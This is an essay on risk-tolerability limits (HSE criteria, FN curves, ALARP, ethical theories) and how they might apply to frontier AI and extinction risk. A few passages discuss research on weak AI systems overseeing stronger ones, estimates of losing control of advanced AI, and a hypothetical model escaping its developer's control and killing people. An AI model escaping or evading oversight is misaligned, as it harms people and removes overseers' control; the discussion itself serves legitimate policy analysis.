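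A rule that limits only each person's risk gives companies a reason to spread danger instead of removing it. An employer whose most dangerous job carries a yearly risk of death of 1 in 500 could bring each worker under the limit by dismissing him after three months and hiring another. Four people would then each face a risk of 1 in 2,000, and the expected number of deaths would stay the same. HSE prevents this by assessing the job for a "hypothetical person" with a fixed pattern of exposure, no matter how often the employer replaces the real worker. Sharing a danger can still be fair when somebody has to face it, as when firefighters take turns at the worst task. But sharing it fairly doesn't excuse an employer who rotates staff to avoid paying for a guard rail.

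Averages can also hide who is exposed. HSE observed that a national average risk for hang-gliding would be meaningless, because almost nobody counted in it hang-glides. For a similar reason, it rejected a proposal from Barnes to limit the average risk to workers at a plant to 1 in 5,000, since the result would depend on whether the operator counted temporary staff and others who were hardly exposed.

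In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But HSE found that unscrupulous landlords were skipping simple safety checks on heating systems to save money, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average. The tenants had a stronger complaint than their risk alone would suggest, because their landlords benefited from exposing them to it.

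Some risk limits depend on who is exposed. Koessler and colleagues point out that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Patients and pupils may be more vulnerable than other people, and prisoners cannot leave.

### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risks to their health or property. The right cannot be absolute, because then no one would be allowed to drive past a pedestrian. Hansson holds that it can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger other people, for example, but those people are allowed to drive too, and everyone gets food delivered by lorry.

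This is more demanding than HSE's "wider interest of society". HSE's limit allows a plant to expose a villager to a risk of 1 in 10,000 even if all the benefits go to people in distant cities, as long as the operator keeps reducing the risk where it reasonably can. Hansson would ask what the villager gets and whether her share is fair, so a token benefit, such as a free chatbot from a company whose owners make billions, might not be enough.

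Electricity probably passes his test. It kills about 1 in a million people in Britain each year, but HSE notes that it saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. Nearly everyone who could be electrocuted also benefits from electricity. AI might likewise come to benefit nearly everyone it puts at risk. If better drugs cut a woman's yearly risk of death by five in a million and AI accidents added one in a million, her overall risk would fall even if she never used a model herself.

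It is hard to decide what to count as part of the exchange. If each AI release has to benefit everyone it endangers, one person who wants nothing from modern medicine could block them all. If the exchange covers the whole economy, almost any release would pass, because nearly everyone gains something from the economy. Hansson's emphasis on the whole system prevents one person from blocking every release, but it lets companies count benefits that have little to do with their own models. His test also doesn't produce a numerical limit, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 might be fair to a patient whom AI could cure but unfair to her healthy neighbour.

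The problem is harder for people in countries without AI companies. A resident of Malawi might use no frontier model, own no shares in an AI company and have no vote in the country where the company is based. She could still die in an AI-enabled pandemic, and perhaps more easily than an American, because she lives further from a good hospital. When HSE refers to the interest of society, it can assume that the people at risk and the people who benefit belong to the same society, but that assumption doesn't hold for her.

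Shrader-Frechette considered a similar case in 1991, when she wrote about companies that move hazardous work and products to poor countries. Defenders argued that local people agreed to this and gained jobs. She doubted that people with little information and few ways to earn a living could give consent that would justify the risk, and she did not think that a benefit alone could replace consent. Her argument seems at least as strong for AI, where the people exposed may get no jobs and nobody has asked for their consent.

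Getting consent from everyone would be impossible, however, because someone among the eight billion people at risk would always refuse. The same requirement would also stop new vaccines and aircraft, which can harm people who never agreed to them. Refusing to release a model can impose risks too, for example on patients who would have lived longer with a treatment it would have helped find. Shrader-Frechette's objection is therefore a better argument for requiring special justification when people cannot consent than for prohibiting the risk altogether.

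Future people can neither consent to a risk nor collect compensation for it. HSE recognised in its nuclear document that regulation can shift risk from people alive now to a later generation. Future people may also inherit benefits, such as cures and wealth. A decision as large as whether to build advanced AI would also affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. Someone born in 2100 might exist only because of a reckless release, and she could then hardly complain that it made her worse off. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most people still think it would be wrong to leave her a ruined world, which suggests that more matters than whether particular individuals have a complaint.

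### Before or after anyone knows who dies

Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so a large number of headaches cannot outweigh a death. They disagree about when to make the comparison for risky policies.

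If an AI system would end the common cold for all eight billion people but give each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of being killed by a side effect, about 8,000 people would die. Before anyone knows who will die, each person can weigh a lifetime without colds against a tiny risk. Many would accept the risk, and those who wouldn't have only a small complaint. But each person who dies loses far more than anyone else gains. Contractualists who judge the policy beforehand (*ex ante*) can permit it, while those who judge it by how it turns out for each person (*ex post*) have to say that the 8,000 could reasonably reject it.

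Judging policies afterwards seems to forbid too much. Elizabeth Ashford, a British philosopher, objected in 2003 that this would rule out air travel, since falling aircraft occasionally kill people on the ground and no single passenger's convenience is worth a life. Scanlon had held that people may impose a risk if they take enough care, but it is hard to say how much care is enough without weighing many small benefits against a few deaths. He later moved towards judging policies beforehand.

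That approach also seems to permit a lottery in which a government chooses one citizen in a million for lethal medical experiments that benefit everybody. Each citizen might improve her prospects by agreeing to the lottery, yet almost nobody thinks the government may then seize the loser. Johann Frick, who defends judging risks beforehand, replied in 2015 that each stage of a policy must be justifiable when somebody carries it out. Once the government knows whom it is about to kill, that person has a stronger complaint than anyone else. The AI system that cures colds has no such stage, because nobody picks out a victim.

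The two approaches treat the size of the population differently. In a village of 1,000 people, a one-in-a-million risk to each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing anyone. Among eight billion people, deaths are practically certain. Someone who judges the policy afterwards therefore has a reason to be much stricter about a technology that reaches the whole world, while someone who judges it beforehand can accept one in a million in both places, because each person's prospects are the same.

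Even the more permissive approach doesn't let a developer rely on averages. The person in Malawi who faces the risk and gets no benefit has worse prospects from the start, so she can object before anybody dies. Her complaint may be small if her risk is small, and the contractualist has to compare it with what a user would lose if the developer withheld the model. That loss is also small for a user who wants quicker emails, but it is large for one with a fatal disease.

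### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians think these disputes distract from how many people die. If each person's life matters equally, a policy that kills fewer people is better, other things being equal, whether or not anyone could have identified the victims in advance.

A government might have enough money for only one of two safety measures. The first would cut the annual risk of death for each of 1,000 villagers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, saving an average of 0.9 lives a year. The second would cut the annual risk for everyone in the world by one in a billion, saving an average of eight. A strict limit on individual risk would require the government to protect the villagers, and on average about seven more people would die each year as a result. Utilitarians ask what the government could tell the families of those people, who would take little comfort in the fact that their relatives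 had faced only a small risk.

Opponents answer that a villager who faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 has a stronger claim than any stranger who faces one in a billion. They say that adding up the strangers' tiny claims treats the world as one large person trading a danger in one place for a danger in another. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, made this objection to utilitarianism in general. It is persuasive when the strangers would gain only convenience, but less so here, because eight of them would otherwise die, and each of those deaths is as great a loss as a villager's.

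Utilitarians can still support limits on individual risk for practical reasons. If companies could put any amount of risk on a few people, they would probably choose those least able to sue or move away, and would then have less reason to make their products safer. People also suffer when they live in fear or feel that others have sacrificed them. But utilitarians would treat the limit as a useful rule and give it up where following it led to too many deaths.

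For AI, she would want the total number of deaths stated beside any individual limit. She would reject a model that exposed everyone to a 1 in a million annual risk of death and brought only better advertising, because it would kill 8,000 people a year for very little benefit. She might approve a model that exposed everyone to risk at the British public limit, killing 800,000 people a year, if it prevented a million deaths a year and no safer model could do the same. Many of the 800,000 would be people the model would not have saved, and Hansson would want to know what they had received in exchange.

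## Limits on accidents that kill many people

Individual risk can be the same whether many people die in one accident or in separate ones, so regulators also limit societal risk, usually with a graph called an FN curve.

### How an FN curve works

An FN curve plots a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, F, on the vertical axis.

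| Deaths in the accident | Yearly frequency | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 |

An accident that kills 500 people also kills at least 50, so F at N = 50 is the sum of the last two rows, 1.1 in 10,000. F at N = 5 is the sum of all three, 1.11 in 1,000. The curve therefore falls or stays level from left to right.

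Adding up F for every value of N gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is 0.015 for this plant. This works because an accident that kills 500 people counts towards F at every N from 1 to 500, once for each death.

A regulator can draw a limit, called a criterion line, on the same graph. A plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. The line's height sets how much risk the regulator allows overall, and its slope sets how much rarer an accident must be if it kills more people.

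### Canvey Island

Britain's best-known limit of this kind is defined by one death toll and one frequency. In 2001, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

HSE based the limit on the level of risk that ministers had accepted at one place, Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. About 30,000 people lived there, close to a group of oil, gas and chemical installations. Two official studies, published in 1978 and 1981, estimated the danger. According to HSE, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was "just tolerable".

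The ministers made a political judgment about an existing site, where closing the plants would have eliminated jobs and moving the residents would have been very expensive. Their decision shows that they would accept that much danger at Canvey. The word "just" suggests they would have refused slightly more, but the evidence for that is weaker. The decision doesn't show what they would have accepted from a new plant with fewer benefits.

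*Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (Williamson, 1992), by HSE's chief inspector of explosives, puts the "Canvey point" at 500 deaths, not 50, with the same frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. The paper describes the limits that a government advisory committee had drawn up for moving dangerous goods. HSE wrote in 2001 that this committee had endorsed HSE's limit, but its account of the criterion doesn't explain the difference. Both figures could be accurate for Canvey if almost any accident there large enough to kill 50 people would have killed 500. But a line through 500 deaths permits accidents of every size ten times as often as a parallel line through 50. The ministers' decision could therefore support either limit, and somebody at HSE had to choose between them.

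HSE's limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all of one company's chemical units at one location, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE meant it particularly for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as when a company wants to keep running a chemical works beside a housing estate. HSE's doubts about using the limit for dams and stadiums would apply at least as strongly to an AI model with users worldwide.

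Classifying a societal risk as "intolerable" also did not mean that HSE would force operators to reduce it. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reported that, by HSE's estimates, about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of these sites that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators were to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and make larger changes when old equipment needed replacing. The guidance called risks above the limit "uncomfortably high" rather than "intolerable". *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the wording probably changed because HSE did not enforce the limit.

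A plant can cross a limit on societal risk without changing anything, which makes the limit difficult to enforce. If a council approves 500 new houses nearby, the same explosion would kill more people. According to the summary of responses to HSE's 2007 consultation, *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, some companies thought it unfair to penalise industry for decisions made by planners and developers. But when asked whether societal risk should be considered in controlling such sites, 97% of the 76 people and organisations that answered agreed that it should.

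### The same 50 deaths in AI law

California's law on frontier AI and the two federal texts that follow it also use 50 deaths, probably by coincidence. HSE's limit is a risk threshold because it pairs the 50 deaths with a frequency, while California's is only a harm threshold.

Adding HSE's frequency would settle some cases that the statutes leave open, such as the earlier example of a pathogen attack that would kill 60 people. At a 1% chance per month, the yearly risk is more than 500 times HSE's limit, and at 0.01% it is six times the limit. A court that applied the British figure would find both risks intolerable without having to decide what "imminent" means. But it would also need a reason to think people should tolerate the same risk from an AI model as from the Canvey refineries, and an estimate of the risk good enough to compare with the limit.

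### From one point to a line

A single point does not set a limit for accidents that kill 10 people or 10,000. To set those limits, someone has to draw a line through the point and choose its slope.

The simplest choice is a slope of −1, which requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times rarer. The formula is then F(N) = 0.01/N. A slope of −2 requires such an accident to be a hundred times rarer, and the line through the same British point is F(N) = 0.5/N².

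| Accident kills at least | Permitted yearly frequency, slope −1 | Permitted yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | About 8 in a sextillion |

The steeper line is much stricter about disasters, as its supporters intend, but looser about accidents that kill fewer than 50 people. If it extended down to single deaths, it would permit one fatal accident every two years. A plant that followed it exactly could expect about 0.8 deaths a year, around 11 times as many as a plant that followed the slope −1 line up to 1,000 deaths. Countries that use a slope of −2 reduce this problem by starting their lines at ten deaths. But a regulator who makes a line steeper without lowering it permits more small accidents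 and fewer large ones.

Adding up the values of the slope −1 line across accident sizes gives the expected deaths it allows. For a plant exactly on the line for every accident size up to 1,000 deaths, the total is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 expected deaths a year. If the line continued to 8 billion deaths, the total would be only about 0.23. Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest accident adds roughly 0.023, because accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare on this line.

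A slope of −1 counts as neutral about the size of accidents, because an accident at the permitted frequency adds 0.01 expected deaths a year whether it kills 50 people or 50,000. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), which Sandia National Laboratories carried out, says that experts typically regard this slope as "risk neutral", but also reports that the International Maritime Organization recommended it to reflect a risk-averse attitude. Someone who copied the maritime rule to be especially cautious about large accidents would not get that extra caution.

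### Extinction under the two kinds of limit

HSE's broadly acceptable level of risk to an individual, if applied to human extinction, would permit a chance of one in a million per year. The slope −1 line would permit 1.25 in a trillion per year, which is 800,000 times stricter. That line gives no extra weight to large accidents, so the difference comes entirely from counting how many people would die.

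Someone who prefers the looser figure can argue that the line is unfair to a global technology because it sets an allowance for one industrial site with a town next to it. If 30,000 people at Canvey could bear that much risk for the benefits they and their country received, perhaps eight billion people should bear proportionately more for a technology that benefits all of them. Multiplying the allowance by the ratio of the two populations, about 270,000, gives a limit on extinction of roughly 1 in 3 million per year.

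This kind of scaling has a precedent. Williamson reported a proposal to multiply the tolerable risk per tonne of cargo handled at Canvey by the country's total volume of trade. A national risk at the resulting level would deserve special scrutiny but would not necessarily be intolerable.

Under the scaled limit, extinction counts the same as 270,000 separate disasters that each destroy one town. When a disaster destroys one town, people elsewhere can look after the survivors, remember the dead and rebuild. After extinction nobody could do this, and no later generations would be born. Many people think this makes extinction worse than the same number of deaths spread over thousands of years, and they would reject the scaled limit even if everyone shared the benefits.

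### How far countries differ

The lines that regulators use differ in height and slope. The table gives the frequency above which an accident is unacceptable under each rule. The HSE figures assume a line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point, and the rest follow from the formulas in the Federal Railroad Administration review.

| Rule | 10 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
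| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −1 |
| Britain, HSE's limit for one site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −1 |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | −1 |
| US standard for liquefied gas plants | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | −1 |
| Belgium, installations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | −2 |
| Netherlands, installations | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | −2 |
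| Switzerland, installations and tunnel sections | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | −2 |

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the loosest British rule permits a frequency 100,000 times as high as the Swiss rule does. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that gives an even lower Swiss figure, 1 in 100 billion, which matches the level below which the Swiss treat a risk as negligible.

Part of this difference comes from units. The British transport rule applies to a whole community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss rule applies to each 100 metres of a road tunnel. A 10-kilometre tunnel has 100 such sections, so if every section were at the Swiss limit, the tunnel could have an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 10 million years. That limit is only 1,000 times stricter than the British one.

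The slope explains more of the difference between the limits. Belgium, Hong Kong and the American gas standard all permit an accident with ten deaths once in 10,000 years. At 1,000 deaths, the Belgian limit is 100 times stricter than the other two, because its slope is −2 and theirs is −1. Engineers in these places who agree about how often tanks burst can still need different safety measures to satisfy their regulators.

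Belgium and Hong Kong also set the allowed frequency of accidents that would kill more than 1,000 people at zero. The Federal Railroad Administration review notes that a frequency of zero may be hard to prove. This rule would ban every AI model with any chance of contributing to more than 1,000 deaths.

Germany at one time set safety distances around plants without using accident frequencies. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes how officials chose certain accidents as reference cases and required enough distance between a plant and its neighbours to protect them if one happened. The system ignored larger accidents, such as the collapse of a whole tank. It resembles AI rules that list catastrophic outcomes without giving their probabilities, since both avoid calculations that nobody trusts. But anyone who leaves out the collapse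 of a tank has presumably decided that it is unlikely enough to ignore, which is still a judgment about acceptable frequency, even if no number is given.

The American review calls the acceptability of a level of risk "a subjective judgement" and says that no mathematical model can determine it. For trains carrying natural gas, it recommended the slope −1 line from the gas standard, partly because this line fell in the middle of the range that other regulators used. A middle position is a sensible choice for an agency that has to defend itself against complaints from both sides, but it gives the people beside the track little reason to accept the risk, since the middle would move if more countries adopted Swiss limits.

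Companies have made their own choices where regulators left gaps. Stanley and colleagues, safety consultants, found that similar British sites with similar hazards sometimes used targets orders of magnitude apart, often with little justification. They suggested a standard method, in which an existing site should aim to keep the chance of an accident that kills ten people below 1 in 100,000 per year, and a new site below 1 in a million. Both figures include a tenfold reduction, on the assumption that a site may have about ten possible accidents of similar size. That factor is mostly a convention, and companies could instead count the possible accidents at each site. Allowing ten times more risk to neighbours of an old plant than to neighbours of a new one is a moral judgment, though the high cost of rebuilding old plants may justify it.

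### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

Scale aversion means treating one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Regulators sometimes defend it by pointing to public opinion. The Federal Railroad Administration review, for example, says that people consider one crash that kills ten worse than ten crashes that kill one each, and that steep lines reflect this aversion.

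HSE looked for evidence of such an aversion and found little. O'Donnell summarised a 2008 literature review, which concluded that people react more strongly to some accidents, but mainly because those accidents are frightening, seem to be the fault of a company or government, or suggest that worse may follow. The number of deaths alone cannot explain the reaction. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody immediately but still transformed American attitudes to nuclear power.

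If this is right, a steep line poorly represents what people care about. It would give the same weight to a coach crash and a leak of nerve gas if both killed 40 people. It would also give too little weight to a small accident that reveals a serious danger. For AI, the third reason may be the most important. People would learn much more about the future from a model that escaped its developer's control and killed two people than from a familiar kind of industrial accident that killed 50.

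However, evidence about public reactions can't settle whether scale aversion is right. People might be wrong to be indifferent to the size of accidents, or they might dislike large accidents without having a good reason to let more people die in small ones. The 2007 consultation listed whether to include a "scale aversion factor" under technical comments, along with questions about how to count the substances stored on a site. Calculating the factor's effect is technical, but deciding whether 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents is a moral judgment.

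One accident that kills many people may be worse than several smaller ones that kill the same number in total. An accident that injures thousands can overwhelm every hospital in a region, so some people die who would have survived a smaller one. A town that loses half its people may lose its school, its employers and most of the relatives who would have cared for the orphans. But an analyst could count much of this additional harm directly. If overwhelmed hospitals would cause 200 more deaths, she can put 1,200 deaths in the calculation instead of 1,000 and keep a slope of −1. Scale aversion is needed only if large losses of life are worse even after she has counted these effects, which is most plausible where a whole people, language or species would disappear.

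The main argument against giving extra weight to large accidents is that it leaves other people less safe. Suppose a government can afford one of two measures. The first removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which saves 0.1 lives a year on average. The second prevents one ordinary road death every five years, which saves 0.2. A strongly scale-averse government will choose the first. Over a century, that choice will lead to about ten more deaths on average than the second would, because people will keep dying in road accidents too small for the regulator's limit to cover.

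### Fairness and catastrophe

Many people want to share risks equally, and many want to avoid catastrophes. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, showed in a 1980 paper, *Equity and Public Risk*, that a regulator who scores policies only by the number of deaths they cause can't always do both.

Sharing risk equally can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. Under one policy, a particular worker will certainly die. Under another, two workers each face an independent 50% chance of death. Both policies cause one death on average. The second shares the risk equally, so someone who values equity may prefer it. But it has a 25% chance of killing nobody and a 25% chance of killing both workers. A regulator who considers only the number of deaths would have to be willing to risk two deaths for a chance of none to prefer it. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would rather have one certain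 death.

Keeney's proof extends this to more people and smaller risks. If the risks are independent and the average number of deaths stays the same, sharing the danger more equally makes both very low and very high death tolls more likely. A regulator who scores death tolls in a way that always favours the more equal distribution must therefore be risk-seeking about the number of deaths.

Keeney's proof shows only that one formula about death tolls cannot capture both equity and caution about catastrophes. The two can still be compatible. If the two workers draw lots and exactly one of them dies, they face equal risks and there is no chance of two deaths. A regulator can also consider fairness separately instead of trying to express it through the number of deaths.

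An AI catastrophe could be an extreme case of the conflict. If a model might cause human extinction, everyone faces the same chance of being killed by it, but the possible catastrophe is as large as it can be. A company could create this risk while complying with every limit on individual risk, and it could truthfully say that nobody faces more danger than anyone else.

### Inconsistent verdicts

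Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander made a different objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). They argued that criterion lines lead to inconsistent decisions, because a plant passes or fails only on the worst point of its curve.

Suppose the limit is the slope −1 line through HSE's point. The only possible accident at one plant would kill ten people and has a frequency of 1.5 in 1,000 per year. The limit for ten deaths is 1 in 1,000, so the plant fails. The only possible accident at a second plant would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.5 in 10,000 per year. The limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000, so this plant also fails.

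The company then proposes to toss a coin and build the plant it selects. Before the toss, the frequency of accidents is the average for the two plants: 0.825 in 1,000 for ten or more deaths, and 0.75 in 10,000 for 100 or more. Both are below the line, so the proposal passes, even though the company is certain to build a plant that the regulator has just rejected.

Expected deaths are a consistent measure here, because each plant would cause 0.015 deaths a year on average, and so would the coin toss. A plant that follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths would pass, even though its expected deaths are 0.075 a year, five times as many as either rejected plant.

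Evans and Verlander preferred to judge a plant by an average over its whole curve. A regulator averse to large accidents could still give each death in them more weight before calculating the average. That would make the decisions consistent, but the regulator would have to choose the weight, so the moral question would remain and be easier to see.

The objection is strongest against using a line to make the final decision. The FN curve itself is still useful, because the expected number of deaths doesn't show whether people would die in many small accidents or a few large ones. An average of 0.075 deaths a year could mean one worker killed every 13 years or a million people killed once in 13 million years, and few regulators would want to decide about the second case from the average alone. O'Donnell compared several measures of societal risk and found the expected number easy to understand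 but less informative than an FN curve.

HSE moved in the direction that Evans and Verlander recommended. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE noted that recent research had questioned mathematical scale aversion, and told inspectors to judge sites by potential loss of life, another name for the expected number of deaths. A separate 2009 report for HSE, which O'Donnell also summarised, found some support for considering scale in the decision as a whole but concluded that most opinion was against building it into the estimate. Keeping scale out of the estimate means that an analyst reports how many deaths to expect, and an official who gives large accidents extra weight has to say so.

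Inspectors who used the new measure instead of scale aversion still relied on ministers' earlier judgment about Canvey Island. HSE calculated its upper boundary for expected deaths by drawing a line with a slope of −1 through the 2001 point. It gave the boundary as 75,000 without a unit, which matches 0.075 deaths a year if HSE was counting in millionths. It also assumed, by convention, that risks became broadly acceptable at about a hundredth of the upper line, whereas the transport committee had set its negligible level at a thousandth.

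### Numbers for human extinction

None of the national lines was meant to cover eight billion deaths. The British line has only one fixed point, at 50 deaths, and extending the line to eight billion means multiplying that number by 160 million. A few people have proposed limits for extinction directly, and their numbers rest on quite different premises.

The best-known precedent is from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the project continued.

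The story may not be accurate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that the physicists had shown the reaction was impossible and that the figure came from a misunderstanding. If he was right, nobody ever compared a real estimate with a limit of three in a million.

Even as a story, the limit depends on a strong assumption. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in a world of about 2.3 billion people amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who might have been born later. Compton would have had to think that a few officials and scientists could accept this risk on behalf of everyone, including people in neutral countries, because it would be worse if Germany built the bomb first. Germany had surrendered by the time of the first test in July 1945, so the same risk would then have needed a different justification.

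Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the "Compton constant" after this episode. It is the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Tegmark and three colleagues, tested whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in four kinds of game. Much weaker supervisors succeeded about half the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in the other three. Tegmark estimated the Compton constant for a race to build such AI at above 90%, and urged companies to calculate their own figures before releasing the most powerful systems.

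Despite its name, the Compton constant is an estimate of a risk, not a limit on it. The risk is loss of control, which would not necessarily kill everyone. The games differ greatly from a real attempt to control a superintelligent system, so the 90% figure depends heavily on whether their results carry over. Someone who accepts that figure hardly needs a precise limit, because almost any limit would forbid the race. But if a company calculated a Compton constant of 1 in 10,000, nobody could decide from the definition alone whether it should proceed. To use the constant as Compton reportedly used his number, somebody would have to set a highest permitted value and give a reason why humanity should accept it.

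Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has come closer to giving such a value. He often compares AI with nuclear power, and has suggested that the chance of extinction should be no more than about one in 100 million per year. With eight billion people, that is 80 expected deaths a year. This limit is 100 times stricter than HSE's broadly acceptable level for an individual and 8,000 times looser than the slope −1 line. It depends on the premise that extinction deserves a much stricter limit than a single death or a reactor accident, but that a very small chance of it is still permissible.

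A comparison with natural dangers gives almost the same number. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019, from how long humans have survived, that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. If a regulator copied the American nuclear goal and let AI add 0.1% of that figure, the limit would be 1 in 87 million per year. But the estimate is an upper bound, so the true natural risk could be far lower, and the limit would then be lower too. The calculation also assumes that a danger nobody chose can justify a company in adding to it.

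Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, reached a much stricter limit in 2004. Some physicists had argued that a particle collider was safe because data from space put the chance that it would destroy the earth below 2 in 100 million. Kent replied that, with six billion people alive, this only showed that the expected number of deaths was below 120. He argued that consistency with the rules on radiation would require a chance of no more than about one in a quadrillion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. He assumed that a project that might kill everyone should meet the same standard for each expected death as a hospital or power station that might expose people to radiation. The physicists who assessed the American collider also had separate theoretical reasons for ruling out a catastrophe.

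Showing that an AI system meets Kent's limit, or the slope −1 line's 1 in 800 billion, would be practically impossible. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the problem in 2010. Suppose the estimated chance of extinction is one in a trillion, but the argument behind that estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If extinction would have a 1 in 1,000 chance given such a mistake, the overall chance is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Lowering the estimate to one in a quadrillion would not noticeably change the overall chance.

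Supporting one of these strict limits therefore means supporting a ban on any system that could plausibly cause extinction, at least until people understand such systems much better. That may be the right policy. To justify accepting a larger chance of extinction, opponents would have to weigh the benefits of AI as well as the deaths it could cause.

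## ALARP and the price of a prevented death

In Britain, an operator that meets every risk limit must still reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). To apply this duty numerically, somebody has to put a price on preventing a death.

### The legal test

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board had to protect its miners as far as was "reasonably practicable", and the judges had to decide what that meant. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the trade association for British pipeline operators, quotes their answer, which is that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may refuse a safety measure only by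 showing "a gross disproportion between them".

The test favours the miner. The owner has the burden of proof, so if nobody can tell whether a measure is worth its cost, the owner has to adopt it. The owner must also adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth. The judges did not specify how much more, and HSE notes that the courts have never given authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion.

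### From good practice to arithmetic

An operator starts with good practice, meaning the controls in official codes, recognised standards and the normal practice of its industry. HSE expects these controls as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* does not allow an operator to use cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. Many operators can stop at good practice, because the people who wrote the standard have already weighed the costs and risks.

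Where good practice is not enough, the operator asks, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and lists the possible measures. HSE thought only a minority of operators would find nothing left to do short of closing the plant.

For each measure on the list, the operator then asks, "Why have I not done it?" The answer does not always need numbers. For example, an engineer might explain that a second valve would block access to the first. But if a measure looks reasonable and the operator cannot show that its cost is grossly disproportionate, the operator must adopt it. If this is true of several measures, the operator must adopt them all. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, says the operator cannot choose a much cheaper measure that protects people less.

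Cost-benefit analysis comes last. The operator divides the cost of the measure by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent, and compares the result with the official value of preventing a fatality. If a measure costs £8 million per death prevented and the official value is £2 million, the proportion factor is 4. The operator may refuse the measure only if a factor of 4 counts as gross disproportion.

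The checklist's example is a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. Each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE valued removing this danger completely at £9,283 in 2003 prices. It multiplied this by a disproportion factor of 10 and concluded that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

The sum is this low because the explosion, which would kill 20 people, has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening while the plant exists. Removing the danger therefore prevents 0.005 deaths on average. A neighbour who finds £93,000 too low could dispute the price of a death, the factor of 10 or the estimated probability, but better engineering evidence would help only with the probability.

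### Where the figures come from

HSE's price for preventing a fatality was about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. UKOPA adjusted the 2001 figure for retail price inflation to get about £2.5 million for 2025, and tells operators to treat this as a minimum. The same adjustment to the 2008 figure would give about £3 million, so the choice of starting year changes the price by roughly a fifth.

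HSE took the price from the government department that appraises new roads. The price covers lost output, medical costs and a "human cost", which accounts for most of the total and depends on what people would pay to make themselves slightly safer. If 100,000 people would each pay £25 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2.5 million to prevent one death on average, though hardly any of them would agree to die for that sum.

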